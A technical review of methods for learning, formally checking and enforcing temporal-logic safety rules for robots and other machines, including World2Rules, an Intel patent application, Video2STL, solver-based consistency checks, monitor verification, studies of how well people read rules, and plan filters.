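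The second level is a weak test because almost any difference is enough to separate one report from one scene. If a language model adds a landing aircraft that is not in the report, the pair will probably pass.

The third level is much stricter, but its result depends on the order in which the program considers the pairs. Suppose pair A contradicts pairs B and C, which agree with each other. The program keeps only one pair if it starts with A, but two if it starts with B. If it has to discard too many pairs, it starts again in a random order, up to a fixed number of times. Wang and colleagues describe the result as the largest consistent collection, but trying a few orders does not guarantee that.

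The fourth level removes both rules based on a few faulty records and rules about rare accidents. If the broadest rule covers 100 unsafe examples, the program deletes a rule that covers 19, even if all 19 were real.

Wang and colleagues prove that, before this deletion, the rules classify every accepted training example correctly. This follows almost directly from the third level, which accepts only examples that the rules classify correctly, and it does not cover the discarded examples. After the deletion, they can prove only that the rules are "negative-safe", meaning that the rules raise no false alarms on the accepted safe examples. The name is misleading for a filter, because an empty rule set, which never raises an alarm, is also negative-safe.

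### What the runway test measured

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on 38 scenarios kept out of training. Of these, 28 were serious real runway incursions, including a near miss at New York's JFK airport in 2023. The researchers constructed the other ten from common patterns. The scenarios gave 44 unsafe and 44 safe examples.

After training on 300 reports, World2Rules produced 15 rules with an F1 score of 94.0%. The language model GPT-4o scored 70.4% when it wrote rules directly from the reports, but it had no routine traffic to learn from, so the gap does not measure the benefit of the solver alone. Running Popper once on all the extracted data, without the second and third levels, gave 50.8%.

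For a filter, recall matters more than F1. Recall is the share of unsafe cases that the rules flag, and each unsafe case they miss is a false accept. World2Rules had a recall of 88.6%, catching 39 of the 44 unsafe cases and missing five. It raised no false alarms, which increases its F1 score but does not reduce the risk to the aircraft in the five missed cases.

The single run of Popper also raised no false alarms, so its F1 score implies that it caught only 15 of the 44. World2Rules caught 16 when it had ten reports. Popper, which lacked the intermediate checks, therefore did about as well with 300 reports as World2Rules did with ten.

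With so few examples, the true error rates are uncertain. Even if the 44 unsafe examples were a random sample, five misses would be consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 4% to 25%. None of the 44 safe examples caused a false alarm, but the true false alarm rate could still be several percent, enough to cause many needless alarms a day at a busy airport.

The researchers also wrote a rule set by hand, using the same predicates, to confirm that the predicates could describe the scenarios. Because it was written for this purpose, it is not a fair baseline for the learned rules. It classified all 88 examples correctly, which shows that the five misses came from the learned rules and not from a limit of the predicates.

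The results could be worse in operation. People wrote the facts for the test scenarios, so the test doesn't measure any errors a model would make when extracting facts from a new situation. The rules also never ran inside a planner, so nobody knows whether an alarm would come early enough to stop an aircraft.

### Intel's design for checking each command

The patent application by Leon and colleagues describes a complete system that uses a neural network to generate rules from robot data and then checks each command against those rules.

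The network's inputs describe the robot, the task and the situation. A file in a standard format describes the robot, and a set of acceptable end states defines the task. For stacking blocks, the end states could be sensor readings that show one block on top of the other. The situation is a sequence of commands and sensor readings. Images first go through an image-recognition network. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and keep a summary of what came before, then turn each input into a list of numbers, and the program joins the lists.

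Another recurrent network uses the combined list to write rules one statement at a time. At each step, one output gives a probability for every possible kind of statement, and the program picks a kind. A second output identifies a sensor, and a third gives a value. For the cart, the kind of statement, sensor and value might be "stay below", "speed" and "0.5 m/s". This repeats until the network produces a marker that ends the rule set.

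To train this network, engineers need records labelled with valid rules. Leon and colleagues expect experts to annotate the records, or a separate system to extract the rules from demonstrations. The network therefore learns to reproduce rules that have already been found, rather than finding them in raw logs. For values, training minimises the squared difference from the label, which penalises errors in both directions equally. If the correct limit is 0.5 m/s, a limit of 0.7 m/s receives the same penalty as a limit of 0.3 m/s, although only the higher one lets the cart drive too fast.

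A planner and a simulator generate commands and sensor readings, without rule labels, for adapting the network to a new robot. The network is then trained further and must still reproduce the labelled rules for the old robot. Its internal representations of the two robots must also become so similar that a second network cannot distinguish them. Meeting both requirements does not show that the limits in the rules suit the new robot. For example, a heavier cart may need a longer stopping distance, and the simulated data has no label for that distance.

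At run time, the network generates a new rule set for each command and sensed state. The simulator predicts the sensor readings the command would produce, and a verifier calculates the robustness of the plan under the rules. The system then accepts or rejects the command. The application does not describe a fallback controller.

Because the network writes new rules for every command, the limits can adapt to the situation, but nobody has time to review a rule before it is used. The application also allows the program to choose statements at random according to their probabilities, so the same command in the same situation could pass once and fail the next time.

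Leon and colleagues claim "guaranteed safe execution", but the robustness check shows only that the predicted behaviour satisfies the generated rules. A dangerous rule can produce a higher robustness score than a safe one. Suppose the controller commands 1.2 m/s when the cart is next to a person. Under a limit of 0.5 m/s, the robustness is −0.7 and the command fails. If the network mistakenly writes a limit of 5 m/s, the robustness is +3.8 and the command passes. The application also mentions reachability analysis during training, which searches for behaviour that breaks a requirement, but someone still has to supply the right requirement.

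The guarantee would therefore depend on correct rules, an accurate simulator and reliable sensor readings. The application reports no experiments testing any of these, and patent offices don't test whether a design works before publishing an application.

### Video2STL

Intel's network sets both the form of a rule and its numbers. In *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model proposes only the form, as STL formulas with blanks for the numbers, and data from successful robot runs fill in the blanks.

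For each manipulation task, the model first watches a video of a person doing it and lists the events in order, using a fixed vocabulary with terms such as "grasped", "released" and "static". If something important has no term, the model must report the gap instead of inventing a predicate. Working from this list, the model then writes the formulas. For pushing a cube to a goal, one of them is

F[0,H] (toward_goal and F[0,h] at_goal).

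This requires the cube to make progress towards the goal within time H and to reach it within a further time h. The model may not set H, h or the distance that counts as "at the goal".

A program sets these numbers from 70% of the successful runs. For an upper limit on an error, it typically takes the 95th percentile so that a few extreme samples cannot loosen the rule much. It then tests each formula on the other 30% and keeps the formula if roughly nine in ten of those runs satisfy it.

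In the cube task, every formula passed. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.6 proposed 11 formulas for a four-legged robot from a video of a dog on a treadmill. The researchers dropped one because their program could not calculate its predicate, and only four of the other ten passed a similar test against recorded robot runs. Because these tests use only successful runs, they can remove formulas that a robot's normal behaviour violates but not formulas that permit too much.

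Passing the test did not guarantee good results either. All six formulas that Gemini 3.1 proposed passed, but the controller trained with them missed the target speed in every trial at 1.9 m/s and above. Controllers trained with formulas from GPT-5.6 and Qwen 3.8 reached the target speed in every trial, up to 2.1 m/s. Other settings also differed, so the formulas may not be the only cause.

Atasever and colleagues used the formulas as rewards, which are scores that a robot learns to raise by trial and error. They ran the experiments in simulation and did not use the formulas to accept or reject anything at run time. The table gives averages over four manipulation tasks. "At some point" counts trials in which the robot met the task's success condition at any time, even if it later undid its work.

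| Source of the reward | Success at some point | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Video2STL formulas | 85.8% | 67.0% |
| Hand-designed reward | 81.5% | 59.5% |
| Reward code written by a language model | 65.0% | 42.3% |

The worst result came from a task in which the robot had to stand a peg upright. With the Video2STL formulas, the peg was upright at some point in 59% of trials but at the end in only 5%. With the hand-designed reward, the figures were 98% and 47%. Unlike the task's own success condition, the formulas required the robot to let go of the peg. The program had learned from the successful runs that a peg leaning by up to 15.9 degrees counts as upright, but this peg tips beyond 11.8 degrees. The robot often let go too early, and the peg fell.

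A filter with this threshold would accept a command to release a peg that leans by 14 degrees. Held-out runs from the same source may not expose the error, particularly if the gripper was still supporting the peg while it leaned. An engineer could find the error from the peg's height and width.

### A library of rules in plain language

*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that filters plans before a robot acts, but its rules are ordinary sentences. The system keeps them in a library called the constraint space and uses a vision-language model to evaluate plans, without a solver.

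Only a few of the library's rules apply to any one scene, so the system first selects them. GPT-5.5 describes the camera image in words. Another model converts this description, the task and each rule into lists of numbers, and a small trained network uses these to predict which rules apply. Wu and colleagues tested this step on 150 new combinations of scene and task, with 93 rules in the library. The network found 37% of the applicable rules, compared with 24% for a search by similarity of meaning. It selected exactly the right set in four of the 150 cases.

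Given the selected rules, GPT-5.5 then writes a plan. A second vision-language model, the inspector, examines the image, the rules and the plan. It either approves the plan or returns a corrected set of rules for another attempt. After three failed inspections, the robot asks a person for help.

The inspector has to make up for any rules the selection step missed. Wu and colleagues tested three inspector models on 390 cases from 30 new scenes. The best was right in 97.7% of cases (9 errors) and the worst in 90.0% (39 errors). They do not report how many of these errors were false accepts, so we cannot tell from accuracy alone how well the filter protects people.

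The system also learns during operation. When the inspector rejects a plan, its correction can add rules to the library and retrain both the selection network and the inspector, but GPT-5.5 must approve the correction first. GPT-5.5 also describes the scene and writes the plan, so it can make the same mistake in all three steps. For example, it may leave a pair of scissors out of the description, the plan and the review. The inspector may still notice them because it sees the original image.

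In a test of this learning process, the system handled five successive groups of ten scenes. The number of final plans that passed inspection and that people judged safe and complete was 3, 4, 2, 2 and 5. With so few scenes, the rise from three to five is weak evidence of improvement. The figures also do not separate plans that the inspector blocked from plans that it passed but people rejected.

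Wu and colleagues also give two examples from a real robot. In one, the robot moved a bottle out of the way before putting a ball in a pot. In the other, it put away a pair of scissors before placing a roll of tape on a shelf. The examples show that written rules can change what a robot does, but two successes are too few to show how often the filter fails. Wu and colleagues say that their system does not replace collision avoidance, low-level safety control or formal verification.

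### Which errors a solver can catch

A solver can find contradictions among a proposed rule and a set of facts and labels, but it cannot check any of them against the actual runway or warehouse.

| Error | Does the solver catch it? |
|---|---|
| The rule flags a safe example or misses an unsafe one | yes |
| Two examples have the same facts and opposite labels | yes, but it can't tell which one is wrong |
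| An extracted fact is false but contradicts nothing | no |
| A predicate has the wrong definition or threshold | only if it leads to a contradiction in the examples |
| No report describes this kind of accident | no |

The peg's threshold is a predicate error that the successful runs did not expose. Similarly, if engineers define near(C, P) as within 1 m but a loaded cart needs 2 m to stop, a clause that uses this predicate can agree with every record until a loaded cart hits someone. Wang and colleagues describe other work in which language models also choose the predicates, which saves effort but can introduce more mistakes that the solver cannot detect.

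World2Rules can keep a false fact even when it leads to a contradiction. For example, a language model may process a report about an aircraft that strayed onto a runway and wrongly record the aircraft as waiting before the runway. The solver may then learn that it is dangerous for one aircraft to land while another waits. A later routine scene with the same facts contradicts this rule, but World2Rules keeps the evidence it accepted first and removes the correct safe example. The fourth level may still remove the bad rule, because a rule based on one misread report usually covers few examples.

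Misread routine scenes have no such safeguard. If the vision-language model wrongly places a waiting aircraft on the runway while another lands, the scene becomes a safe example that contains the facts of an incursion. Once the program accepts this example, no rule can flag that combination of facts, and the program discards real accident examples that contain it. If many reports describe that kind of accident, the program will discard so many pairs that it starts again in a different order. If only a few do, it continues, and the final rules fail to flag that kind of accident. All five of World2Rules' test errors were missed dangers. Misread scenes could explain them, as could the deletion of rules about rare accidents.

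## Checking a learned rule set before it is used

A rule set that agrees with every example can still contradict itself, allow something illegal, or be too weak to keep the robot out of danger. Engineers can check for these faults before the rules go onto the robot. When applied to a learned rule set, "formally verifiable" may refer to any of four checks, which the table lists in order of how much of the finished filter they cover.

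| Check | Question | Answer if the rules pass | Answer if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Can some behaviour obey all the rules, including in the situations they are about? | an example trace | a group of rules that conflict |
| Entailment | Can some behaviour obey the rules and still break a written requirement? | "no such trace exists" | a trace that does so |
| Reachability | Can a model of the robot that obeys the rules reach a hazardous state? | "no", for that model | often a trace that ends in the hazard |
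| Monitor correctness | Can the code and the rule's definition ever give different verdicts? | a proof that they cannot | a trace on which they differ |

### Rules that conflict or never apply

Suppose a learner has found a second rule for the cart, that its speed in a crossing lane is at least 0.8 m/s. The rule set is now

G (d ≥ 2 or v ≤ 0.5)

G (not crossing or v ≥ 0.8).

An engineer can find a conflict between the two rules by using the solver to search for a combination of lane and distance at which every speed breaks a rule. The solver returns "crossing lane, person within 2 m", where the cart would have to move at 0.5 m/s or less under the first rule and at 0.8 m/s or more under the second. Standing still also breaks the second rule, so a filter that enforced both would block every command in that situation. Checking only whether some trace satisfies both rules would miss this conflict,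 because the solver could return a trace in which the cart drives along an empty aisle and never enters a crossing lane.

Conflicts that develop over time are harder to see. Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues (2026), in *STLSAT*, give an example with three rules for an irrigation system:

- At every step from 0 to 100, the flow must reach at least 50 litres a minute at some point 10 to 40 steps later.
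- Whenever the flow reaches 50, it must fall below 5 within 10 steps and then stay there for another 30.
- The flow must always be below 100.

The first two rules conflict. The low period lasts 31 steps, counting its first step, and the window from 10 to 40 is also 31 steps long, so at some step the flow is low throughout the window. If the flow had to stay low for another 29 steps instead of 30, a flow that peaked every 31 steps would satisfy all three rules. A program that learns time limits from data could easily return either 29 or 30. Zamponi and colleagues' tool finds the conflict in under a second and identifies the two rules that cause it.

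One way to answer such questions is to give each time step its own copy of every variable. Melani, Bartocci and Chiari (2025), in *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic*, show how this works for the formula G[2,3] F[0,1] (a ≥ 80). It becomes

(a₂ ≥ 80 or a₃ ≥ 80) and (a₃ ≥ 80 or a₄ ≥ 80),

which a solver that handles both logic and arithmetic can settle. Long time windows need many variables, so Melani and colleagues instead build a tree of the possible ways to satisfy the rules and skip steps at which nothing new happens.

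Zamponi and colleagues, two of whom had worked on this earlier method, found a contradictory formula that it accepted, even though its developers had published a proof that it was correct. While skipping ahead, the program had moved a requirement from step 5 to step 7, past the requirement that it contradicted. An engineer can catch this kind of error by running an ordinary monitor on the solver's example trace, because the trace will break one of the rules. If the solver reports "inconsistent", it gives no trace, so the engineer would need to compare the result with a second solver's.

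A rule can also hold vacuously, which means it holds only because its condition never occurs. Suppose a third learned rule requires the cart to sound its horn when it is in a crossing lane with a person within 2 m. The two speed rules already forbid that situation, so no permitted behaviour triggers the horn rule. To detect this, the engineer adds the formula F (crossing and d < 2) to the rule set and uses a solver to check whether any trace satisfies all the formulas together. The solver finds no such trace and returns the two speed rules as the cause.

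Traces can be vacuous too. If nobody came within 2 m of the cart during a shift, the log from that shift satisfies the cart rule whatever the speed limit, so it is no evidence for a limit of 0.5 m/s. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives an algorithm that finds such traces. Engineers should remove them before counting how many runs support a learned rule.

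Hand-written rules have the same faults. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) notes that existing driving regulations are prone to conflicts. *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024) checked nine highway rules on a laptop in about 80 seconds, and only 467 of the 2,304 possible cases needed the solver. One conflict came from how the researchers had formalised a ban on overtaking on the right and its exception for acceleration lanes, not from the traffic rule itself.

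After finding a conflict, engineers can correct a rule or decide which one takes priority. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a framework that ranks rules. In one method built on it, a trajectory fails if another available trajectory would have broken only lower-priority rules. Ranking the speed limit near people above the minimum speed in crossing lanes would let the cart slow down or stop. But *Towards a Digital Highway Code* argues that no single ranking suits every situation, so a ranking needs as much review as the rules.

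### Comparing learned rules with a written requirement

The entailment check tests whether the learned rules guarantee an existing written requirement, such as a traffic law or a site's speed limit. Zamponi and colleagues explain that a solver can do this by searching for a trace that obeys the rules but breaks the requirement. If no such trace exists, the rules guarantee the requirement.

Suppose the warehouse limits carts to 0.3 m/s within 1 m of a person. The learned cart rule permits 0.5 m/s there, so the solver returns a counterexample such as d = 0.8 m and v = 0.5 m/s. The engineer can then tighten the learned rule or add the requirement to the rule set. If the warehouse instead limits carts to 0.6 m/s within 1.5 m, no counterexample exists and the cart rule passes.

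The same search finds redundant rules. If the other rules already imply a rule, the engineer can delete it so reviewers have less to read. Zamponi and colleagues suggest using their tool this way on mined rules, and also using it to group rules that are worded differently but mean the same thing.

The consistency check has to come first because the solver will report that a contradictory rule set implies any requirement. The solver looks for a trace that obeys the rules but breaks the requirement, and no trace can obey contradictory rules.

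The learned rules and the requirement must also use the same terms. World2Rules, for example, has no predicate for a controller's permission, so its rules could imply "never cross without permission" only by forbidding crossing altogether. If "near" means 2 m in one and 1 m in the other, someone must convert one definition to the other before the solver can compare them correctly.

A counterexample may also be physically impossible. The solver treats a trace as a list of numbers, so it may return one in which the cart jumps from 3 m to 1 m away in a single step. To exclude such traces, the engineer has to describe how the cart moves.

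### Model checking and reachability analysis

According to Manganaris and colleagues, model checking explores every possible execution of a discrete model and either confirms that all of them meet the requirement or produces one that doesn't.

In the cart example, each step lasts 0.5 s, the person stands still, and the brakes can reduce the speed by at most 0.5 m/s per step. The hazard is being closer than 2 m and moving faster than 0.5 m/s. The cart rule permits a speed of 1.5 m/s at 2.1 m, but after one step of the hardest braking the cart is about 1.5 m from the person and still moving at 1.0 m/s, so this step is a counterexample.

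The model checker can miss this hazard if the engineer makes the model "rule-following" by deleting every step that breaks a rule. The cart at 2.1 m then has no next step, so the execution ends and the model checker reports no hazard, although a real cart would keep rolling. The model therefore has to include what the cart does when every command breaks a rule. Filter designers want recursive feasibility for the same reason. If the modeled cart brakes as hard as it can, the counterexample reappears and shows that the rule doesn't make the cart brake early enough. At 1.5 m/s, this cart has to begin braking at least 1 m before the 2 m line.

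Reachability analysis works with ranges instead of single values. Suppose the cart starts between 2.9 and 3.1 m from a person and approaches at a steady speed between 1.0 and 1.2 m/s. After 0.5 s it is between 2.3 and 2.6 m away, and after 1 s between 1.7 and 2.1 m. Part of the last range lies inside the 2 m zone, so the analysis cannot exclude the hazard. For more complicated motion, the computed range usually includes some states that the robot can't reach. A "safe" result still holds for the model, but an "unsafe" one may be a false alarm.

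The model's assumptions about other people matter as much as the rules. Mehdipour and colleagues found that most formal verification of self-driving cars covers only vehicle following, lane keeping and lane changing, partly because a suitable model of the surroundings is hard to find. Some of this work assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, so its results do not necessarily prove safety among human drivers. The example above would also change if the person walked towards the cart.

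The tools limit which rules an engineer can check. According to POSTECH's *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic*, model checking for systems that combine continuous motion with mode switches has mostly covered conditions that must always hold and states that the system must or must not reach. POSTECH's method handles general STL formulas, but it looks for violations only up to a chosen bound.

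### When the model also comes from logs

Engineers who lack a good model of the machine may learn one from its logs. Lamrani, Banerjee and Gupta did this in *Toward Operational Safety Verification Via Hybrid Automata Mining Using I/O Traces* for an artificial pancreas, which measures a patient's blood glucose and sets the rate of an insulin pump. They wanted to know whether a device in use still behaved like the design its manufacturer had verified, and were not learning rules for a filter.

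Their model is a hybrid automaton. It has a small number of modes, equations for how glucose and insulin change, and conditions for switching from one mode to another. The learning program built it in five steps:

1. Find abrupt changes in the recorded signals, which divided the record into 12 segments.
2. Group similar changes, which reduced the segments to three modes.
3. Work out how the controller sets the insulin rate in each mode. In one mode, the program recovered the formula 0.5G + 44.75, where G is the glucose level, which matches the known design.
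4. Fit equations for the changes in glucose and insulin.
5. Learn the conditions for switching between modes.

Reachability analysis then gave the states that the learned model could reach, and Lamrani and colleagues compared these with the states that the manufacturer's model could reach. They distinguish four outcomes:

| States the learned model can reach | Their conclusion |
|---|---|
| all those in the manufacturer's model, and none that are unsafe | the device is safe |
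| only some of those in the manufacturer's model, and none that are unsafe | uncertain, because the device may have changed or the learned model may be wrong |
| some unsafe states, but within the learning method's margin of error | uncertain |
| unsafe states beyond that margin | the device is unsafe |

In the test, the two sets of states were almost identical. A scenario with a clear safety violation appears in the abstract but not in the results section. The glucose readings and meal records came from real patients, while a simulator supplied the insulin signals for one patient.

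The word "safe" in the first row means much less when the model is learned. The program cannot learn a mode that never occurred in the logs, so reachability analysis will not explore it. Lamrani and colleagues measure the model's error as a root mean square over separate traces, which is a kind of average, but a proof needs a limit on the largest error. They also assume noiseless traces and leave formal guarantees to future work.

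The problem is worse if the rules and the model are learned from the same logs. If the cart has only ever driven on dry floors, the learned slow zone may be too short for a wet floor, and the learned model will overestimate how well the cart brakes there. The reachability check will pass because the rules and the model contain the same mistake. An engineer could avoid this by taking the braking figures from a separate test on a wet floor.

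### Checking the monitor's code

The first three checks cover the formulas but not the code that implements them on the robot. A programmer can swap two numbers, use the wrong units or treat a robustness of zero differently than the rule's author intended.

Correct code can still use the wrong definition of "until". In Zamponi and colleagues' version of STL, "A U[2,4] B" requires A to hold from now until B becomes true. In Mission-time LTL, a related logic for true-or-false signals, A only has to hold from step 2. If the rule is "stand still until an operator resets you", a Mission-time LTL monitor could let a cart drive during the first two steps.

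Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, note that software can generate the monitor from the formula, so engineers need not write it by hand. This avoids copying errors, but a mistake in the generator can affect every rule. A verified monitor is the stronger option because it comes with a proof that its output matches the rule's definition on every possible trace. *Synthesizing Efficiently Monitorable Formulas in Metric Temporal Logic* (2023) cites one by Chattopadhyay and Mamouras, for a version of MTL that returns robustness values.

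The flawed proof by Melani and colleagues shows why a computer should check such proofs. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the last. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) cites work by Rizaldi and colleagues that formalised and monitored traffic rules in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. When a full proof would take too much work, engineers can run the monitor and a slow, simple reference program on many random traces and compare the results, which can reveal errors but can't rule them out.

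Even a verified monitor cannot correct a wrong sensor reading.

### Why a rule set that passes may still be incomplete

Suppose the warehouse starts using its carts to carry pipes that stick out 1.5 m in front. The sensor measures d from the cart's body, so a pipe can hit someone while d is still 1.5 m. Every check still passes, because none of them includes the load's length as a variable. The rules remain consistent and imply the site's speed limit, the model cart never enters a state that its engineers listed as hazardous, and the monitor's code matches the formula.

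Engineers can usefully check that the rules cover every hazard on a list, but they have no formal statement of everything that could go wrong. They therefore rely on people who know the warehouse to find missing hazards, and some gaps will show up only in operation.

### How well people can review rules

A reviewer can approve a learned rule, reject it, change a threshold or add an exception. Engineers need to repeat the checks after any edit, because it may undo a limit that the rule set used to imply. For example, a new exception for fenced areas may undo a speed limit.

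All of this assumes that the reviewer understands the formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic rules as interpretable or used a similar term. None of the 25 relevant papers they found had tested the claim on people other than its own authors.

In a later test, 62 adults, some of whom knew formal methods, each saw a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a set of STL rules for one team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some permitted plan would lose, or no plan could obey the rules. They were right 45% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

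Participants usually recognized rules that guaranteed a win but misjudged most of those that allowed a loss, which is the more dangerous mistake. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. A reviewer who did this with the cart's rules would picture the cart slowing down and approve them without considering the case where it is at 2.1 m and moving at 1.5 m/s.

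Experience with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who knew the subject well were as confident when wrong as when right. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or decision trees made no significant difference, although people preferred the English. The rules contained 17 to 49 symbols, and Siu told MIT News that they were much shorter than anything in a real system.

Hurley and colleagues tried to improve reviewers' accuracy by making them work through examples. Participants had to draw three permitted paths that won the game before calling a set of rules valid, or one permitted path that lost before calling it invalid. In one group, a monitor checked whether the paths obeyed the rules.

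| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| no paths required | 62% |
| paths required, no feedback | 66% |
| paths required, checked by a monitor | 67% |

The differences were not significant, but with about 15 people per group, the study could have missed a modest improvement. The overall average of 65% is not directly comparable with the earlier 45%, because this test had only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%.

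Editing a formula may be harder than reading one. Siu and colleagues describe research by Greenman and colleagues in which people who knew LTL made many mistakes when they translated English into formulas but tended to do well when they translated formulas into English. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* reports five surveys over three years that found mistakes even among experts. An expert who wants to add "unless there is a fence" to a formula has to translate from English into LTL, which is the harder direction.

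These studies used games and classroom exercises, so they do not give an error rate for engineers reviewing rules for their own robots. They are still a good reason not to rely on a reviewer's signature alone as a safety check. Siu and colleagues suggest showing reviewers several versions of a rule and asking which is right, or showing examples of permitted behaviour next to each rule. A solver could find those examples, as Roy and Huang's program does when it constructs traces for a person to judge. A warehouse manager can answer a question such as "May the cart be 2.1 m from someone at 1.5 m/s?" without reading any logic. Neither study tested reviewers who received permitted failures from a solver, so it is not yet clear how much these examples would help.

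## Accepting or rejecting a plan before the robot moves

A plan filter checks a robot's plan against a set of rules before the robot moves. It predicts the trace the plan would produce, computes each rule's robustness on that trace, compares the results with a required margin and returns a verdict. In all the work described below, people supplied the rules, so the results are evidence about checking plans, not about learning rules.

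### From a plan to a verdict

Suppose the cart is 3 m from a person standing still, and the planner proposes two plans. For each plan, the table shows the predicted distance, the predicted speed and the robustness of the strict cart rule, G (d ≥ 2 or v ≤ 0.5), at each sample.

| Time (s) | Plan A: d (m) | Plan A: v (m/s) | Plan A: rule | Plan B: d (m) | Plan B: v (m/s) | Plan B: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
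| 0.0 | 3.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.55 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 2.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 2.05 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 2.0 | 1.85 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Minimum | | | 0.10 | | | 0.30 |

Both plans obey the rule, but if the filter requires a margin of 0.15, only plan B passes. The margin allows for errors in the prediction. If the cart ran 0.12 m/s faster than in plan A, it would break the rule at the last sample. Engineers can calibrate the margin from past prediction errors.

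A larger margin prevents more false accepts but causes more false rejects, and a large enough margin rejects every plan. Within 2 m of a person, the rule's robustness is at most 0.5, which the cart reaches by standing still. A filter with a margin of 0.6 would reject even a plan to stay put.

The predicted trace can be wrong because the robot misjudges where things are or because it doesn't follow its plan. In *RTAMT*, Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) describe a library of STL monitors and use it to tell such causes apart. On a simulated Toyota service robot, they monitored one hand-written rule for the whole system and one each for perception, planning and control. The planning rule required every path to stay more than 0.2 m from perceived obstacles for 3 s. When they fed the planner false waypoints, the robot hit a desk, and the planning rule was violated before the system rule was.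 The monitors only reported the violations, and no filter stopped the robot.

A plan check can also be too weak, as the thresholds in that test show. A path with 0.25 m of clearance would pass the planning rule, but a robot that followed it perfectly would still break the system rule, which required more than 0.3 m of true clearance.

A filter can allow for an uncertain state estimate by checking the rules for every state within the estimate's error and acting on the worst result. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review by a company founder, gives the example of a warehouse robot that moves at 1.2 m/s and needs 0.95 m to stop, including the distance covered during its reaction delay and a 0.2 m margin. If something blocks the sensor's view and the robot can rely on only 0.8 m of clear floor, the filter should refuse the command regardless of the planner's confidence.

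### Traces that end too early

A plan covers only the next few seconds, so its trace may end before a rule's time window does. Han, Li and Yin (2025), in *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic*, distinguish three cases. An unfinished trace satisfies a rule if every possible continuation would satisfy it, and violates the rule if every continuation would violate it. Otherwise the verdict is undecided.

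Suppose a trace ends with the cart 1.8 m from a person and moving at 0.6 m/s. The trace violates the strict cart rule, whatever happens later. Under the rule that allows half a second for braking, the trace is undecided because the cart may still slow down in time.

A filter can't refuse every undecided plan, because a rule that says "always" with no end time stays undecided on every good trace, since the cart might speed up later. Accepting every undecided plan is dangerous. Suppose a rule gives the cart 3 s to slow down once it is within 2 m of someone, and each plan covers 2 s. A plan in which the cart never slows down is undecided, because it ends before the 3 s are up. If the filter checks each new plan from scratch, the 3 s start again every time, and the cart can keep its speed indefinitely. The filter should check the recorded trace and the predicted one together, so that deadlines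 that began before the new plan still apply.

The length of the plan also limits what the filter can decide. To evaluate a rule at one moment, the filter needs samples covering the total length of the rule's nested time windows. For the cart's slow-down-and-stay-slow rule, F[0,0.5] G[0,2] (v ≤ 0.5), that is 2.5 s. On live data, the monitors of Yamaguchi and colleagues wait until the end of that period to evaluate the rule, which is too late to prevent a violation. The filter doesn't have to wait, because a predicted trace already contains the later samples. But if the rule must hold at every moment, the filter can fully check only the first 0.5 s of a 3 s plan.

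Deshmukh and colleagues' monitor computes the lowest and highest robustness that the finished trace could still have, so the filter can reject the plan as soon as the highest value falls below the margin.

A monitor can decide even earlier if it has a model of the machine, because the model rules out physically impossible continuations. Suppose a plan ends with the cart 2.3 m from a person and moving at 1.5 m/s. The robustness at that sample is 0.30, the same as plan B's. But with the brakes assumed in the model-checking example, the cart needs 1 m to slow to 0.5 m/s and has only 0.3 m. A model-based monitor therefore returns "violated", while a monitor without a model returns "undecided".

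Han and colleagues do most of this computation in advance, using the model to find the set of states from which the machine can still satisfy each remaining part of the rule. At run time, the monitor tracks which parts remain and checks whether the current state is in the corresponding set. Han and colleagues prove that the monitor raises no false alarms and misses no violation that has become unavoidable.

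The proof assumes an exact model with no outside disturbances, so it does not cover a person who starts walking. If the monitor finds no violation, it returns "feasible", which means only that some sequence of controls would satisfy the rule, and the planner may choose a different one. The method does not accept an "or" between timed formulas, so it can handle the strict cart rule but not the rule that allows time for braking in its current form.

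### The cost of monitoring

Computing robustness is fast. In the slowest setting that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested, a Python monitor took about 0.5 ms per sample on a desktop computer. In a separate comparison, their C++ monitors were roughly ten times faster than their Python monitors.

Checking time grows with the number of plans and rules. A 4 s plan with ten samples a second has 40 samples, so checking it against one rule would take about 20 ms at the slowest rate. Checking 15 plans against ten rules would take 3 s, or about 0.3 s if C++ gave the same speed-up here. A time of 0.3 s may be acceptable for a planner that updates once a second, although a small robot's computer would probably be slower than a desktop. These times don't include predicting the traces.

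### What to do after a failed check

The simplest response is to refuse the plan and ask for another. If the filter returns only "no", the planner may propose nearly the same thing again. For plan A, a more useful answer would be "speed near people, at 1.5 s, short by 0.05". The planner can then slow down at that point and leave the rest of the plan alone. (A planner that keeps adjusting until it passes may also find gaps in the rules.)

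*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a language model plans household chores. The robot is in the kitchen and must reach the toilet, and two rules require it to enter the bedroom before the living room and the living room before the bathroom. The model first proposes walking to the bathroom. The filter rejects this and reports which rule it would break, so the model proposes the living room. The filter rejects that too and reports the other rule. The model then proposes the bedroom, living room, bathroom and toilet, in that order, and the filter accepts this plan.

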